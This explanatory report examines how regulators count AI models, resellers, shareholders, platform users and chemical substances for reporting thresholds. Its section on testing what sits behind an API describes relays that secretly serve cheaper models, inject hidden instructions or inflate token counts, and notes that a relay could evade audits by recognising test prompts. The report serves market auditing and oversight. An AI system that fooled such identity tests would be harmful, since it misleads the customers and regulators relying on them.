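Unauthorised resellers serve people who can't buy access from the official providers or find it too expensive. OpenAI doesn't sell API access in China, Russia or Iran, and its terms forbid customers from reselling their access. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services, which they call shadow APIs, in the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of them, and only one had a valid company registration in China. Four had shut down by the time the researchers wrote up their results. Resellers like these won't file reports with the government, and they look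 like ordinary customers to the developer.

### One model, two products or eight offers

The hypothetical company sells its model Main under two names. Each name is available through the company's own API, two clouds and one aggregator. An agency could count this as one model, two products or eight offers, where an offer is one name at one seller.

If every seller had to report the frontier models it offers, the agency would receive filings from four companies and could easily count eight models instead of one. Five developers with the same arrangements would produce 40 entries for five models. The agency could also receive four incident reports about a single fault in Main.

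A developer's records can, by contrast, undercount its customers. Suppose the 8,000 EU business customers in the earlier example are only those who buy from the developer directly. Another 5,000 buy through the first cloud, 3,000 through the second and 6,000 through the aggregator, and 4,000 firms appear on two of these lists. The developer's records show only the 8,000 direct customers, one of which is the aggregator. The four lists add up to 22,000 customers, or 18,000 different firms once duplicates are removed. Main therefore exceeds the AI Act's threshold of 10,000 business users, even though the developer's records put it below that number.

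Only the company that trained a model should therefore file on it, because any other filing would be a duplicate. But every seller should report its own customers, as Röttger and colleagues proposed for user numbers, because nobody else knows them. Each seller would also have to give the developer's entry number, so that the agency could add the customers to one model rather than eight. To remove the 4,000 duplicate customers, the agency would still have to match firms across the sellers' lists. Companies have similar difficulty identifying shareholders who hold through brokers.

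Counting tokens would avoid the matching but would depend on the sellers' meters. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, sent identical requests to the official APIs and to 20 relays, third-party services that pass requests on to a model. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API. For one question, the official API counted 36 tokens and two relays counted 4,416. The relays may have added hidden instructions to each request or inflated the figures. The researchers could check billing at only one relay, and it charged for the extra tokens.

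### China's two-layer register

China already registers models and the apps built on them separately. A company files with the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, if its public generative AI service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. An app that directly calls a filed model, through its API or otherwise, goes through a lighter registration with the regulator's local office. Once the app is live, its operator must display the model's name and its filing or registration number prominently or on the product page.

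The current totals come from *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice that the regulator (国家网信办) published on 20 November. The table adds earlier totals from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and, for August, from *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) by the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经).

| Date | Services filed nationally | Apps and functions registered locally |
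|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In 2025 the national list grew by 446 services and the local lists by 330 apps. In the first ten months of 2026 the local lists grew more, adding 520 apps while the national list added 497 services. In September and October alone, local offices registered 224 apps, compared with 133 national filings. More companies may be building on existing models, or local offices may have become stricter, but the totals don't show which.

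None of these figures counts frontier models. The register has no compute or capability threshold, and the latest batch of services includes three that run on phones. It counts services, so a developer with two services built on one model could appear twice. A model that only the developer's staff use, such as Internal, would not appear. The totals are also cumulative. The November notice mentions one changed filing but no withdrawals, so the 1,245 may include services that have closed.

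Separate lists of filed models and registered apps are useful only if people don't combine them. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) puts the city's share of filed models at 30 percent and its share of models and apps combined at 35 percent. Beijing's 147 registered apps were about 34 percent of the national total at the end of 2025. A combined share can't be higher than both separate shares, so the city probably used different dates or totals.

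Some companies also appear in China's register of algorithms. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview of Chinese AI rules by the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026), a company that provides a service generating synthetic text, sound or images must file its algorithms if the service could influence public opinion, and so must the company that supplies the technology. One product can therefore lead to two filings from two companies.

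The rule on displaying filing numbers is the part most worth copying because it lets outsiders trace an app to its model and lets an agency count the apps that depend on one filing. It works only if the app company tells the truth about which model it calls.

### Testing what is behind an API

A reseller can advertise Main and send the requests to a cheaper model. The connections on both sides are encrypted, but the reseller has to decrypt each request before passing it on, so it can switch the model, change the instructions or edit the answer without the customer noticing.

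The main tests for this compare the reseller's answers with reference answers known to come from the real model. For an open model, the tester can generate these by running the published weights. For a closed one like Main, they have to come from the developer's own API.

Gao and colleagues devised an equality test that needs only the text that models produce. The tester collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from each source, then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt position by position and counts the matches. If answers from the same source match each other noticeably more often than answers from different sources, the sources probably differ. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial versions of four Llama models for less than a dollar each and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

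The test also detects compression, watermarking and fine-tuning, so a difference doesn't have to mean a different model. Some hosts' versions differed more from Meta's weights than an entirely different model would have. None of the reporting laws described so far would count a compressed Llama as a new model. A positive result is therefore a reason for whoever keeps a register to ask the host what it changed.

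*DiFR* (2025) describes a test that checks where each token from the API ranks among the probabilities a reference model assigns. The tester must run the reference model locally, which an agency could do for Llama but not for Main, unless the developer helped. The tool LLMmap sends a fixed set of questions and looks for the known model with the most similar answers. *KBF* (2026) uses facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, which one model reliably gets right and another reliably gets wrong.

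The cheapest method relies on language models being bad at choosing at random. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick from short lists, such as letters, numbers or colours, and recorded how often each model chose each option. An audit takes 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) addressed the harder problem of detecting a reseller that replaces only some of the answers.

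| Test and trial | False alarms | Missed substitutions |
|---|---|---|
| Equality test, simulations by Gao and colleagues | Set at 5% | 22.6% at the median, mostly for compressed or watermarked models |
| Equality test, trial by Zhang and colleagues | 4.67% | 18.67% |
| LLMmap, trial by Zhang and colleagues | 3% | 5% |
| Random choices, Miao and colleagues | Set at 5% | Under 0.5% of all decisions wrong, for four advertised models |
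| Mei and colleagues | Met its criterion on all 26 honest endpoints | Detected 10% substitution with a few hundred requests |

These rates somewhat overstate the tests' accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' trial used only six endpoints, three that served the advertised model and three that did not. In Miao and colleagues' average, 15 of every 16 cases are substitutions, so even a 5 percent false alarm rate would add only about 0.3 percentage points to the overall error rate.

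False alarms matter much more when most sellers are honest. Suppose an agency uses LLMmap to check 1,000 offers, of which 20 serve the wrong model. At the rates in the table, it would catch 19 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 29 of the 980 honest ones. Only about four in ten flags would be correct, so the agency would need another kind of evidence before accusing anyone.

The problem is much more common among unofficial resellers. Zhang and colleagues tested eight advertised models at each of three shadow APIs, and 11 of the 24 endpoints (46 percent) failed the LLMmap check. Two of the services claimed to sell GPT-5, but the answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. One of the two charged the official GPT-5 price. However, three of the 11 failures were mix-ups between versions or modes of DeepSeek's own models, which the Commission's rule might well treat as one model.

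A model could pass an identity check and still behave differently from the original. Gemini-2.5-flash passed at all three services, but it answered about 37 percent of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 83.82 percent through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money.

Wu and colleagues' sample of 20 relays was newer and broader, and it included services that charge the official price or more. They tested the relays' versions of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with questions that these models usually answer correctly and cheaper ones usually don't. Seven of the ten low-priced relays gave significantly different answers from the official API for at least one model, as did two of the ten others. With so few relays, the gap between the price groups could be chance (p = 0.07).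 When the researchers retested 35 combinations of relay and model 11 to 18 days later, seven had changed from significantly different to not, or the reverse.

They avoid calling this substitution because a relay's hidden instructions can lower a model's score without any substitution. In an early pilot, removing an instruction to refuse some requests coincided with a rise in Opus's score from 6 to 20 out of 40.

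Substitution with a related model is also hard to detect. The researchers simulated a relay that secretly answered some Astra requests with GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model. Their test flagged only 4 percent of cases when the relay used Luna for a quarter of requests, and 77.7 percent when it used Luna for half. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that a relay could evade the test by recognising its questions and sending only those to the real model.

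These tests are good enough for an agency to sample the market and estimate how many offers provide the advertised model. They are much less useful for finding an unregistered model, because the agency has no reference answers for it.

### Composer 2 and the model beneath it

In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes AI coding software, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A developer found out in a few hours, according to VentureBeat. He routed the software's traffic through his own computer and read the model's internal name, which included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, and soon blocked it again.

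Cursor confirmed the connection, and one of its founders called the omission a mistake. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base and describes further training on data that was mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Moonshot had no complaint, and said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership. There were therefore two companies, Cursor and Fireworks, between a Composer user and the developer of the original model.

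A Cursor executive said the Kimi base accounted for roughly a quarter of Composer 2's total compute, which means Cursor added about three times as much as Moonshot had used. That is about nine times the Commission's one-third threshold, so in Europe Cursor would count as the provider of a modified model, with duties of its own. An accurate register would list Composer 2 as a separate model with Kimi as its parent.

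Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May, built from the same Kimi checkpoint, with Cursor's own training using 85 percent of the compute, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026). It's less clear whether the two Composers count as one model or two. The Commission treats everything a provider makes from its own large training run as one model, but here Moonshot did the large run.

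## Shareholders and platform users: counting people through intermediaries

A developer that sells a model through clouds and aggregators can't see most of its final customers. American companies can't see most of their shareholders either, because most investors own shares through brokers. Online platforms have a related problem with visitors who never log in, since the platform can see the browser but has to guess who is using it. Lawmakers in the United States and the EU have nonetheless based heavy duties on such headcounts, with nearly opposite rules about whom to count.

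### Section 12(g) and the holder of record

Under Section 12(g) of the US Securities Exchange Act, a company whose shares are not listed on a stock exchange must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and publish regular financial reports if it passes a size test. Congress added the section in 1964 because listed companies had to report, while large companies whose shares traded informally through dealers did not.

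To meet the size test, a company must have more than $10 million in assets (the current threshold) and enough holders of one class of its shares. In 1964 Congress set the second threshold at 500 holders "of record". Under the SEC's Rule 12g5-1, a holder of record is someone listed as an owner in the company's own shareholder records.

That was a sensible shortcut at the time, because many investors had paper certificates in their own names and a company could count the names on its list. Since then most investors in traded shares have moved to "street name", where the company's list shows an intermediary instead of the investor, and the broker keeps a private record of which client owns what. The client is the beneficial owner, who receives the dividends and bears the losses. Most brokers leave their shares with a central depository, whose nominee, Cede & Co., appears on the company's list.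 SEC staff count the brokers behind Cede & Co., but not the brokers' clients.

An invented private company shows the effect.

| Owners | People who own shares | Holders of record |
|---|---|---|
| Founders and employees, in their own names | 300 | 300 |
| Clients of 40 brokers | 10,000 | 40 |
| Investors in one fund set up to buy the shares | 200 | 1 |
| Total | 10,500 | 341 |

This company has 21 times as many owners as the 1964 figure and would still not have had to register. The same way of counting also makes it easier for companies to stop reporting. A company can generally stop reporting under section 12(g) once it has fewer than 300 holders of record, so one with thousands of owners, nearly all of them clients of brokers, can stop while the public still trades its shares. This saves the company the cost of reporting but leaves its investors without the information.

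The SEC had foreseen some of this. Under Rule 12g5-1(b)(3), the beneficial owners count as holders if the company knows, or has reason to know, that the form of ownership exists "primarily to circumvent" the registration requirement. The word "primarily" weakens the rule because pooling investors in a fund nearly always has a legitimate second purpose. A fund that pools 200 investors also spares the company 200 sets of paperwork and gives it one shareholder to deal with.

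### Facebook and the JOBS Act

The best-known test of the rule involved Facebook and never reached a court. In January 2011, Goldman Sachs and a Russian investment firm invested $500 million in Facebook, which was still private, at a valuation of $50 billion. Goldman then planned a single vehicle through which its wealthy clients could invest up to $1.5 billion more. Press reports put the minimum investment at $2 million each, so as many as 750 people could have invested through the vehicle while Facebook's shareholder list showed only one name for them.

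Lawyers disagreed about whether the anti-evasion rule applied. Within weeks Goldman closed the offer to American clients. It blamed the media attention, which was a problem because the law restricted advertising of private share sales. Goldman raised $1 billion from clients abroad. Facebook announced that it expected to pass 500 holders during 2011 anyway and would start publishing its accounts by the end of April 2012. It applied for a stock market listing in February 2012.

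The JOBS Act of April 2012 changed the limit but still counted holders of record. An unlisted company can now have up to 1,999 of them, as long as fewer than 500 are not accredited investors (people the SEC treats as wealthy or expert enough to look after themselves). The Act also stopped counting employees who had received their shares as pay. If the invented company's 300 insiders all got their shares that way, it would have 41 holders.

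Widener Law reports an SEC finding that about 87 percent of the companies then reporting because of section 12(g) would not have had to under the new threshold. The SEC's study cited research suggesting that this reduction was beneficial, so it would concern only those who think the companies' investors needed the reports.

Congress also asked the SEC whether it needed stronger tools against evasion. In October 2012 the staff replied that they had no recommendation. According to Holland & Knight (2012), the staff thought the higher threshold might reduce the motive to evade, conceded that the limit of 500 non-accredited holders might partly undo this, and wanted to wait and see. That is a reasonable answer on deliberate evasion, but it doesn't address street name, which hides owners even when no one intends to evade the rule.

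### Proposals to count the real owners

During the JOBS Act debate, Senator Jack Reed proposed an amendment to count beneficial owners, but it did not make it into the law. In October 2021 Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, argued that the record-holder test no longer matched how people own shares and called for a new definition. The SEC put a revision on its agenda but had not proposed a rule when its chair, Gary Gensler, left in January 2025. A bill that Reed introduced in 2022 would have required reports from private companies above a certain valuation, or above a certain revenue and workforce, regardless of how many shareholders they had.

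There are decent arguments against counting beneficial owners. A company doesn't control who its brokers' clients are, so a trade between strangers, or a fund admitting new members, could push it over the threshold without its knowledge. Someone also has to decide how far to trace ownership through intermediaries. For example, it would be unsatisfactory to count a pension fund with two million members as either one owner or two million.

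The practical objection that the company can't find out the number is weaker. Companies already registered with the SEC must ask brokers how many clients need copies of the documents for shareholder votes. The brokers give a number and needn't give names. A person with accounts at two brokers would count twice, but this error is small next to the gap between 341 and 10,500. The United States still counts holders of record, which is cheap and easy to check, but 2,000 holders of record could represent 2,000 owners or a million.

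### Who is an active recipient

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on "very large" online platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million average monthly active recipients (users) in the EU, or about a tenth of the population. These duties include assessing systemic risks, paying for independent audits, opening data to researchers and paying the European Commission an annual fee (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover. Every platform above a minimum size must publish its user numbers every six months, and the Commission designates those that meet the threshold as very large.

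Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an active recipient of a platform is someone who asks it to host information or is exposed to information it hosts, so viewing content is enough. Recital 77 of the Act and judgments of the EU's General Court explain the definition in more detail.

| Person or program | Does the platform count it? |
|---|---|
| A visitor with no account who refuses cookies | Yes |
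| Someone who looks but buys nothing | Yes |
| One person who uses both the app and the website | Once, where the platform can tell |
| A bot | No, where the platform can tell |
| Someone who lands on the page by accident and sees nothing | The platform may leave them out |
| Someone who sees the platform's content only in a search engine's results | No |

Under the Act, platforms must avoid double counting where they can tell that two visitors are the same person, but they may not track people to find out. Suppose a platform has 30 million logged-in users a month and sees another 24 million browsers that nobody has logged in from. If each of those browsers belongs to a different person who hasn't already been counted, the total is 54 million. If half belong to people who also log in on another device, the total is 42 million and the strict duties don't apply. The platform has no lawful way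 to be certain which total is right.

The minimum length of a visit is also flexible. Garot, in *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)*, notes that the Court accepted minimums from 3 to 45 seconds, depending on the service. Honest counts from a shop and a video app can therefore measure different things. The Commission has been able to set the method in binding rules since the Act passed, but it has published only guidance.

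### Zalando's mixed product pages

Zalando, a German online clothes shop, reported about 83 million monthly visitors, and the Commission designated it in April 2023. Zalando sells its own stock and also lets outside sellers offer goods on its site. Under the Act it is a platform only for the outside sellers, because only their listings are information it hosts for others. Zalando therefore argued that only people who had seen those listings should count, and put their number at about 30 million.

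Zalando had based its estimate of 30 million on outside sellers' share of the value of sales, which is a poor guide to what people looked at. Thirty million is about 36 percent of Zalando's visitors. If 36 percent of product pages were outside sellers' pages and visitors opened pages at random, someone who opened two would have a 59 percent chance of seeing at least one outside seller's page. That would be 49 million people if every visitor opened two pages, and 74 million if each opened five.

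The Court rejected the figure in September 2025 for a simpler reason. Zalando couldn't separate the visitors who had seen outside sellers' information from those who hadn't, so the Commission could treat all 83 million as exposed. Zalando and outside sellers shared one product page when they offered the same item, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025).

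Zalando also complained that the law was too vague to be fair. On its website, it argues that the Commission compared inconsistent figures, because some platforms reported visitors and others reported logged-in customers. It adds that it has had to remove very little content compared with other designated platforms. The Court accepted that loose definitions might lead some platforms to overestimate their users, but saw no harm in this, because platforms with 60 million and 83 million users are both above the threshold and have the same duties. It was more concerned about underestimates, which would let a large platform escape those duties.

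This gives companies near the line a reason to keep better records, which is probably the ruling's best feature. But vagueness still favours a platform that reports a low count, provided nobody checks. Because of its mixed pages, Zalando had to take on duties that fit a social network better than a clothes shop. It has appealed on six grounds, including that the Court wrongly presumed exposure and reversed the burden of proof, according to MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026).

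### The fee cases

The user count also affects what companies pay, because the Commission recovers the cost of supervising these services from them and must make each service's fee proportionate to its number of users. Euronews (2025) puts the total charged in 2024 at €58.2 million, with each provider's fee capped at 0.05 percent of its worldwide profit. That money was for supervision in 2025. For that year, the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) records €42.56 million of fee-funded costs and about 138 full-time staff, or nearly six people for each of the 24 services designated at the year's end.

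An overestimate does matter when companies share a bill. Suppose two platforms with 60 million users each must split €4 million in proportion to their user counts, and one reports 90 million because it includes bots. That platform pays €2.4 million and the other €1.6 million, though both exceed the 45 million threshold with or without the bots.

The Commission knew that providers had counted users in different ways and that some had kept their methods confidential. For the 2023 fees, it therefore ignored their declared numbers and estimated every provider's users with one method, using data from two market research firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb. It attached a description of the method to each company's fee decision.

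Meta and TikTok sued the Commission. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the numbers platforms report and, if it doubted them, asked for more information. It also argued that the estimates departed from the legal definition of an active recipient and discriminated between platforms, and that the Commission had no power to introduce a counting method in a fee decision.

In September 2025 the General Court annulled the decisions on the last point. The reasoning in the General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) has three steps:

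- The Commission may use one common method, and may rely on outside estimates, because what matters for a fee is each service's size relative to the others.
- "Active recipient" must mean the same thing throughout the Act, whether the count serves to designate a platform or to bill it.
- The method is an essential part of the fee, so it belongs in a delegated act, which the member states' experts and the European Parliament can scrutinise first.

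The Commission replied that a detailed method would need updating every year as estimates improved. The Court rejected this argument because the Act's recital gives changing technology as the reason for writing the method into delegated acts.

The platforms' victory was limited. The Court never examined whether the estimates were accurate or treated the platforms equally, as *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* (Tar and Newman, 2025) points out. It also kept the annulled decisions in force until the Commission replaces them, because the companies still owe a fee and refunds could have left the Commission without money for supervision. Meta also objected to the cap. Its spokesperson told Insurance Journal (2025) that companies that make a loss pay nothing however many users they have, and that the rest pay more to make up for it.

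The Commission therefore gained most from the ambiguity, because it could choose a method late and without scrutiny. But as a result it lost two cases, and the legal basis for several years of fees was uncertain.

### What followed in 2026

The Commission appealed both fee judgments. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act* dates the Meta appeal to 20 November 2025. The appeals also postponed the new rules, because the Court gave the Commission up to 12 months after its judgment becomes final, and a judgment under appeal isn't final. In August 2026, Brandstätter's *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* described the method as still unclear, and as a bigger problem for smaller and hybrid services, whose designation could depend on it.

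Stripchat, a pornographic streaming site, is a case of this kind. The Commission designated it in 2023 and withdrew the designation in May 2025. Its owner, Technius, continued its lawsuit, arguing that new user data proved the site should never have been designated, according to Brandstätter (2025), in *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation*. The General Court rejected the challenge on 14 October 2026. The case headnote in InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026) indicates that the Court agreed to rule even though the designation had ended. In November 2025, after withdrawing the designation, the Commission set another fee for Stripchat, which Technius is also contesting, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Technius filed lawsuit seeking annulment of decision imposing supervisory fees to Stripchat*.

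Amazon also lost its challenge to designation and has appealed. The Commission still designates services by the existing method, and in August 2026 it added ChatGPT, as a search engine, along with Reddit and Roblox. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) gives the declared figures as 159.1 million for ChatGPT, 57.2 million for Reddit and 46.6 million for Roblox. No plausible argument about bots or shared devices would take ChatGPT below the 45 million threshold. Roblox is less than 4 percent above it, so a slightly different rule for duplicates could take Roblox below.

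### AI models behind resellers

Section 12(g) shows the risk of counting only a developer's direct accounts, which a developer might do under the EU AI Act's figure of 10,000 business users. A rule against deliberate evasion wouldn't help, because every aggregator has a good commercial reason to exist. The brokers' practice suggests that each seller could report a number without names, so the regulator wouldn't have to match customer lists if it accepted some duplicates. If an app sends some requests to Main and others to a cheaper model, the regulator could follow the platform cases and presume that all the app's users reached Main unless the app can separate them. Separating them should be easier than it was for Zalando, since the app can log which model answered each request. But the regulator shouldn't copy the whole platform definition, which excludes people who see content only through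 a search engine and could, by analogy, exclude everyone who uses Main through a reseller. If the regulator ever charged developers by user numbers, it would first need a binding rule with a stricter way of removing duplicates.

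## Chemicals and greenhouse gases: when two things are one, and how unlike things are added

Companies struggle to find all their shareholders and users, but everyone agrees on what counts as one person. It is less clear what counts as one chemical, because two factories rarely make exactly the same material. Purity, crystal structure and particle size vary, so regulators have to decide which differences make a second chemical. Climate regulators can easily tell methane from carbon dioxide, but they need a way to add the two together if a single reporting threshold is to cover both.

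### Naming a substance under REACH

REACH, the EU's chemicals law of 2006, requires a company to register with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) any substance it makes or imports in quantities of at least one tonne a year. The threshold applies to each company separately, so ten importers that each bring in 900 kilograms of a solvent in a year do not have to register it, although together they import nine tonnes. Companies must supply more data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year.

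A company also has to name its substance, and ECHA's naming rules depend mostly on composition:

- If one constituent makes up at least 80 percent of the weight, the substance takes that constituent's name and the rest counts as impurities.
- If several constituents each make up between 10 and 80 percent, the name lists them, as in "reaction mass of A and B".
- If the composition is unknown or too variable, as with many oil products and plant extracts, the name describes the raw material and the process.

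A product that is 85 percent A and 15 percent B is therefore the same substance as nearly pure A, while a mixture of 75 percent A and 25 percent B needs its own registration. The 80 percent line is arbitrary, and ECHA lets companies depart from it with justification. But two chemists with the same sample will normally give it the same name, whereas two people applying California's AI law may not agree on what counts as "a substantially modified version" of a model.

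Companies that make the same substance must register it jointly. They share safety test results, a lead company submits the common data, and every company files its own dossier with its tonnage and uses. ECHA can therefore count both substances and companies, and the two totals are far apart. According to National Law Review's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* (2025), ECHA checked 15,500 registrations between 2009 and 2024, covering 3,200 substances, or nearly five per substance. The checked registrations were 23 percent of all dossiers, which implies a total of about 67,000.

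Joint registration also gives companies a reason to agree that their products are the same. Safety tests are expensive, and a company that insists its product is different has to pay for its own tests.

### Nanoforms in the EU

The naming rules ignore particle size, which can greatly affect a substance's properties. Titanium dioxide is a white pigment in paint, but particles smaller than about 100 nanometres (a ten-thousandth of a millimetre) are nearly transparent, so manufacturers use them in sunscreen. Smaller particles may also be more toxic, because chemical reactions take place at the surface and a gram of small particles has far more surface than a gram of large ones.

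Since January 2020, REACH has required companies to describe the nanoforms of a substance separately. A nanoform is, roughly, a material in which at least half the particles measure 1 to 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. Titanium dioxide, for example, is still one substance with one joint registration, but a company must list the size, shape and surface treatment of each nanoform within that registration. ECHA's guidance asks for separate data for each nanoform or set of similar nanoforms, according to Chemycal's *Update of the Appendix for nanoforms published*.

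Companies can avoid some testing by grouping similar nanoforms, but they have found it hard to decide which nanoforms are similar enough. ECHA started a two-year "Sameness Project" on this question in August 2023, more than three years after the duty began. The project's researchers reviewed over 1,000 papers to draft a decision tree, then tried it on case studies. These details come from the OECD's *Developments in Delegations on the Safety of Manufactured Nanomaterials and Advanced Materials* (2026), a collection of national updates.

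Germany's chemicals authorities reviewed the nanoform rules after five years. A summary in *Information requirements for substances in nanoform* (2025), from BAuA, the country's occupational safety institute, calls the rules a good first step that needs further adjustment. According to the OECD collection, the authorities found the concept of similar groups too complex for companies to apply with certainty. They also found that companies often leave old dossiers unrevised. The German Environment Ministry's *REACH requirements for nanomaterials in need of revision* (2025) adds that many dossiers lack full data on what the nanoforms are.

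They also identified a gap similar to one that arises with fine-tuned AI models. A customer who buys an ordinary powder and turns it into a nanoform doesn't have to register the nanoform, so the authorities never receive the information. The European Commission has been considering changes to the rules on grouping and on such customers as part of a wider revision of REACH.

### Molecular identity in the United States

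The US Toxic Substances Control Act requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a chemical that isn't on a list called the Inventory. Once production starts, the EPA adds the chemical to the list, and other companies can make it without a notice.

Under EPA's *TSCA Inventory Status of Nanoscale Substances* (2008), a nanoscale version of a listed chemical counts as the same chemical if it has the same molecular identity, meaning the types and number of atoms, the bonds between them and their arrangement in space. Graphite and diamond are different chemicals, although both are pure carbon, because their atoms form different lattices. Two crystal forms of titanium dioxide, anatase and brookite, are different chemicals for the same reason. But ordinary and nanoscale anatase are the same chemical, because EPA regards a particle as a cluster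 of molecules and not as a new molecule.

The statute defines a chemical substance by its "particular molecular identity", so EPA had a good legal reason to treat both sizes as one substance. A listing for either size therefore covered both. Carbon nanotubes and other materials with no larger counterpart still needed a notice. EPA acknowledged that particle size could affect a chemical's properties and risk, but it would have to collect that information in some other way.

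EPA first tried a voluntary programme, which it launched five days after the date of the paper, and approached more than 150 companies. After a year, 29 companies had responded, covering 123 materials, according to *Nanotechnology-Related Environment, Health, and Safety Research*, an article on the national research strategy. A market research firm had estimated that up to 1,000 companies might be making or using nanomaterials.

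The compulsory version came nine years later. EPA's *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017) required a one-time report on each "discrete form" of a listed chemical that a company made at the nanoscale for its special properties. Two forms are discrete if their shapes differ or if their coatings differ. Otherwise, a form counts as new only if it meets three conditions:

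1. The company changed its process in order to change the particles' size or properties.
2. The average particle size moved by more than seven standard deviations of the measured values.
3. At least one of four other properties, such as surface area or surface reactivity, also moved by more than seven standard deviations.

In EPA's example, one form has a surface area of 50 square metres per gram, with a standard deviation of 5. A new version at 85 would meet the third condition because it differs by seven standard deviations. Normal variation between batches would never produce a difference that large, and neither would a process change that only saved money. EPA chose the four properties because they matter for health and safety. It left out the colour of light that a particle emits, which may be the product's whole purpose but has little bearing on its danger.

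### How many reports each rule produced

| Rule | What needed a report | Reports received |
|---|---|---|
| US new-chemical notices, since January 2005 | Nanoscale materials whose molecular identity wasn't on the Inventory | More than 230 by early 2021; almost 300 by mid-2025 |
| US voluntary programme, 2008 | Whatever companies chose to disclose | 123 materials in the first year |
| US one-time rule, 2017 | Each discrete form of a listed chemical | 77 by early 2021; 90 by May 2025 |
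| EU nanoform requirement, 2020 | Each nanoform, or set of similar ones, within a registration | 95 submissions covering 36 substances at the start of 2020 |

Because of the 2008 decision, nanoscale versions of listed chemicals produced no new-chemical notices. The 2017 rule brought in reports on some of them, mostly metals and metal oxides, and raised the American total from about 300 reports to about 390. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell gave an earlier figure of 77 reports under the rule, so EPA received only 13 more in roughly the next four years.

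EPA had expected far more. Its 2020 *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)* forecast 285 respondents a year. Some of the shortfall is due to exemptions in the 2017 rule for companies with sales below $11 million a year, small quantities for research, and materials that companies had already reported as new chemicals or under the voluntary programme. Other companies may have ignored the rule. The total doesn't distinguish exempt companies from those that ignored the rule, and the United States has no separate inventory of nanomaterials to compare it with.

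ECHA expected registrations for about 300 substances, based on Belgian and French national inventories and a Commission catalogue of nanomaterials in cosmetics, according to an ECHA release reposted by Chemycal (2020). Registrations covered only 36, and half of the incoming dossiers failed a basic completeness check. ECHA warned that nanomaterials without a valid registration were on the market illegally, CosmeticOBS reported. Some of the missing substances may not have needed registration, because the French and Belgian inventories include substances from 100 grams a year and REACH requires registration only from one tonne a year. But by comparing registrations with the inventories and catalogue, ECHA knew within weeks that something was wrong and roughly which substances to ask about.

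### Adding methane to carbon dioxide

EPA also runs the US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which has collected yearly figures since 2010. According to J. J. Keller's *EPA extends 2025 GHG reporting deadline* (2026), it generally covers facilities that emit at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, suppliers whose fuel or gas would produce that much if customers burned or released it, and sites that inject carbon dioxide underground. Some kinds of plant, such as cement works, report whatever their size. A gas supplier and the factory that burns its gas may both report the same carbon, so adding the suppliers' total to the emitters' would count it twice.

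To compare a facility with the threshold, the operator converts each gas and adds up the results:

CO2 equivalent = tonnes of CO2 + (tonnes of methane × methane's factor) + the same for each other gas

The factor is the gas's global warming potential, which measures how much heat a tonne of it traps over 100 years compared with a tonne of carbon dioxide. EPA takes the factors from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, and updates them as the science changes. The factor for methane was originally 21, rose to 25 in January 2014 and to 28 in January 2025.

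Suppose a gas processing plant emits 12,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 500 tonnes of methane every year.

| Methane factor | Methane as CO2 equivalent | Plant's total | Over 25,000 tonnes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 10,500 | 22,500 | No |
| 25 | 12,500 | 24,500 | No |
| 28 | 14,000 | 26,000 | Yes |

The plant's emissions are the same in every row, but in 2025 its owner has to start reporting. A revision can also lower a plant's total. The same update cut the factor for nitrous oxide from 298 to 265, so a plant that emits only 90 tonnes of nitrous oxide drops from 26,820 to 23,850 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. It can't stop reporting immediately, because EPA normally requires five consecutive years below 25,000 tonnes, or three below 15,000. That delay keeps a facility near the threshold from moving in and out of the data whenever its emissions dip for a year.

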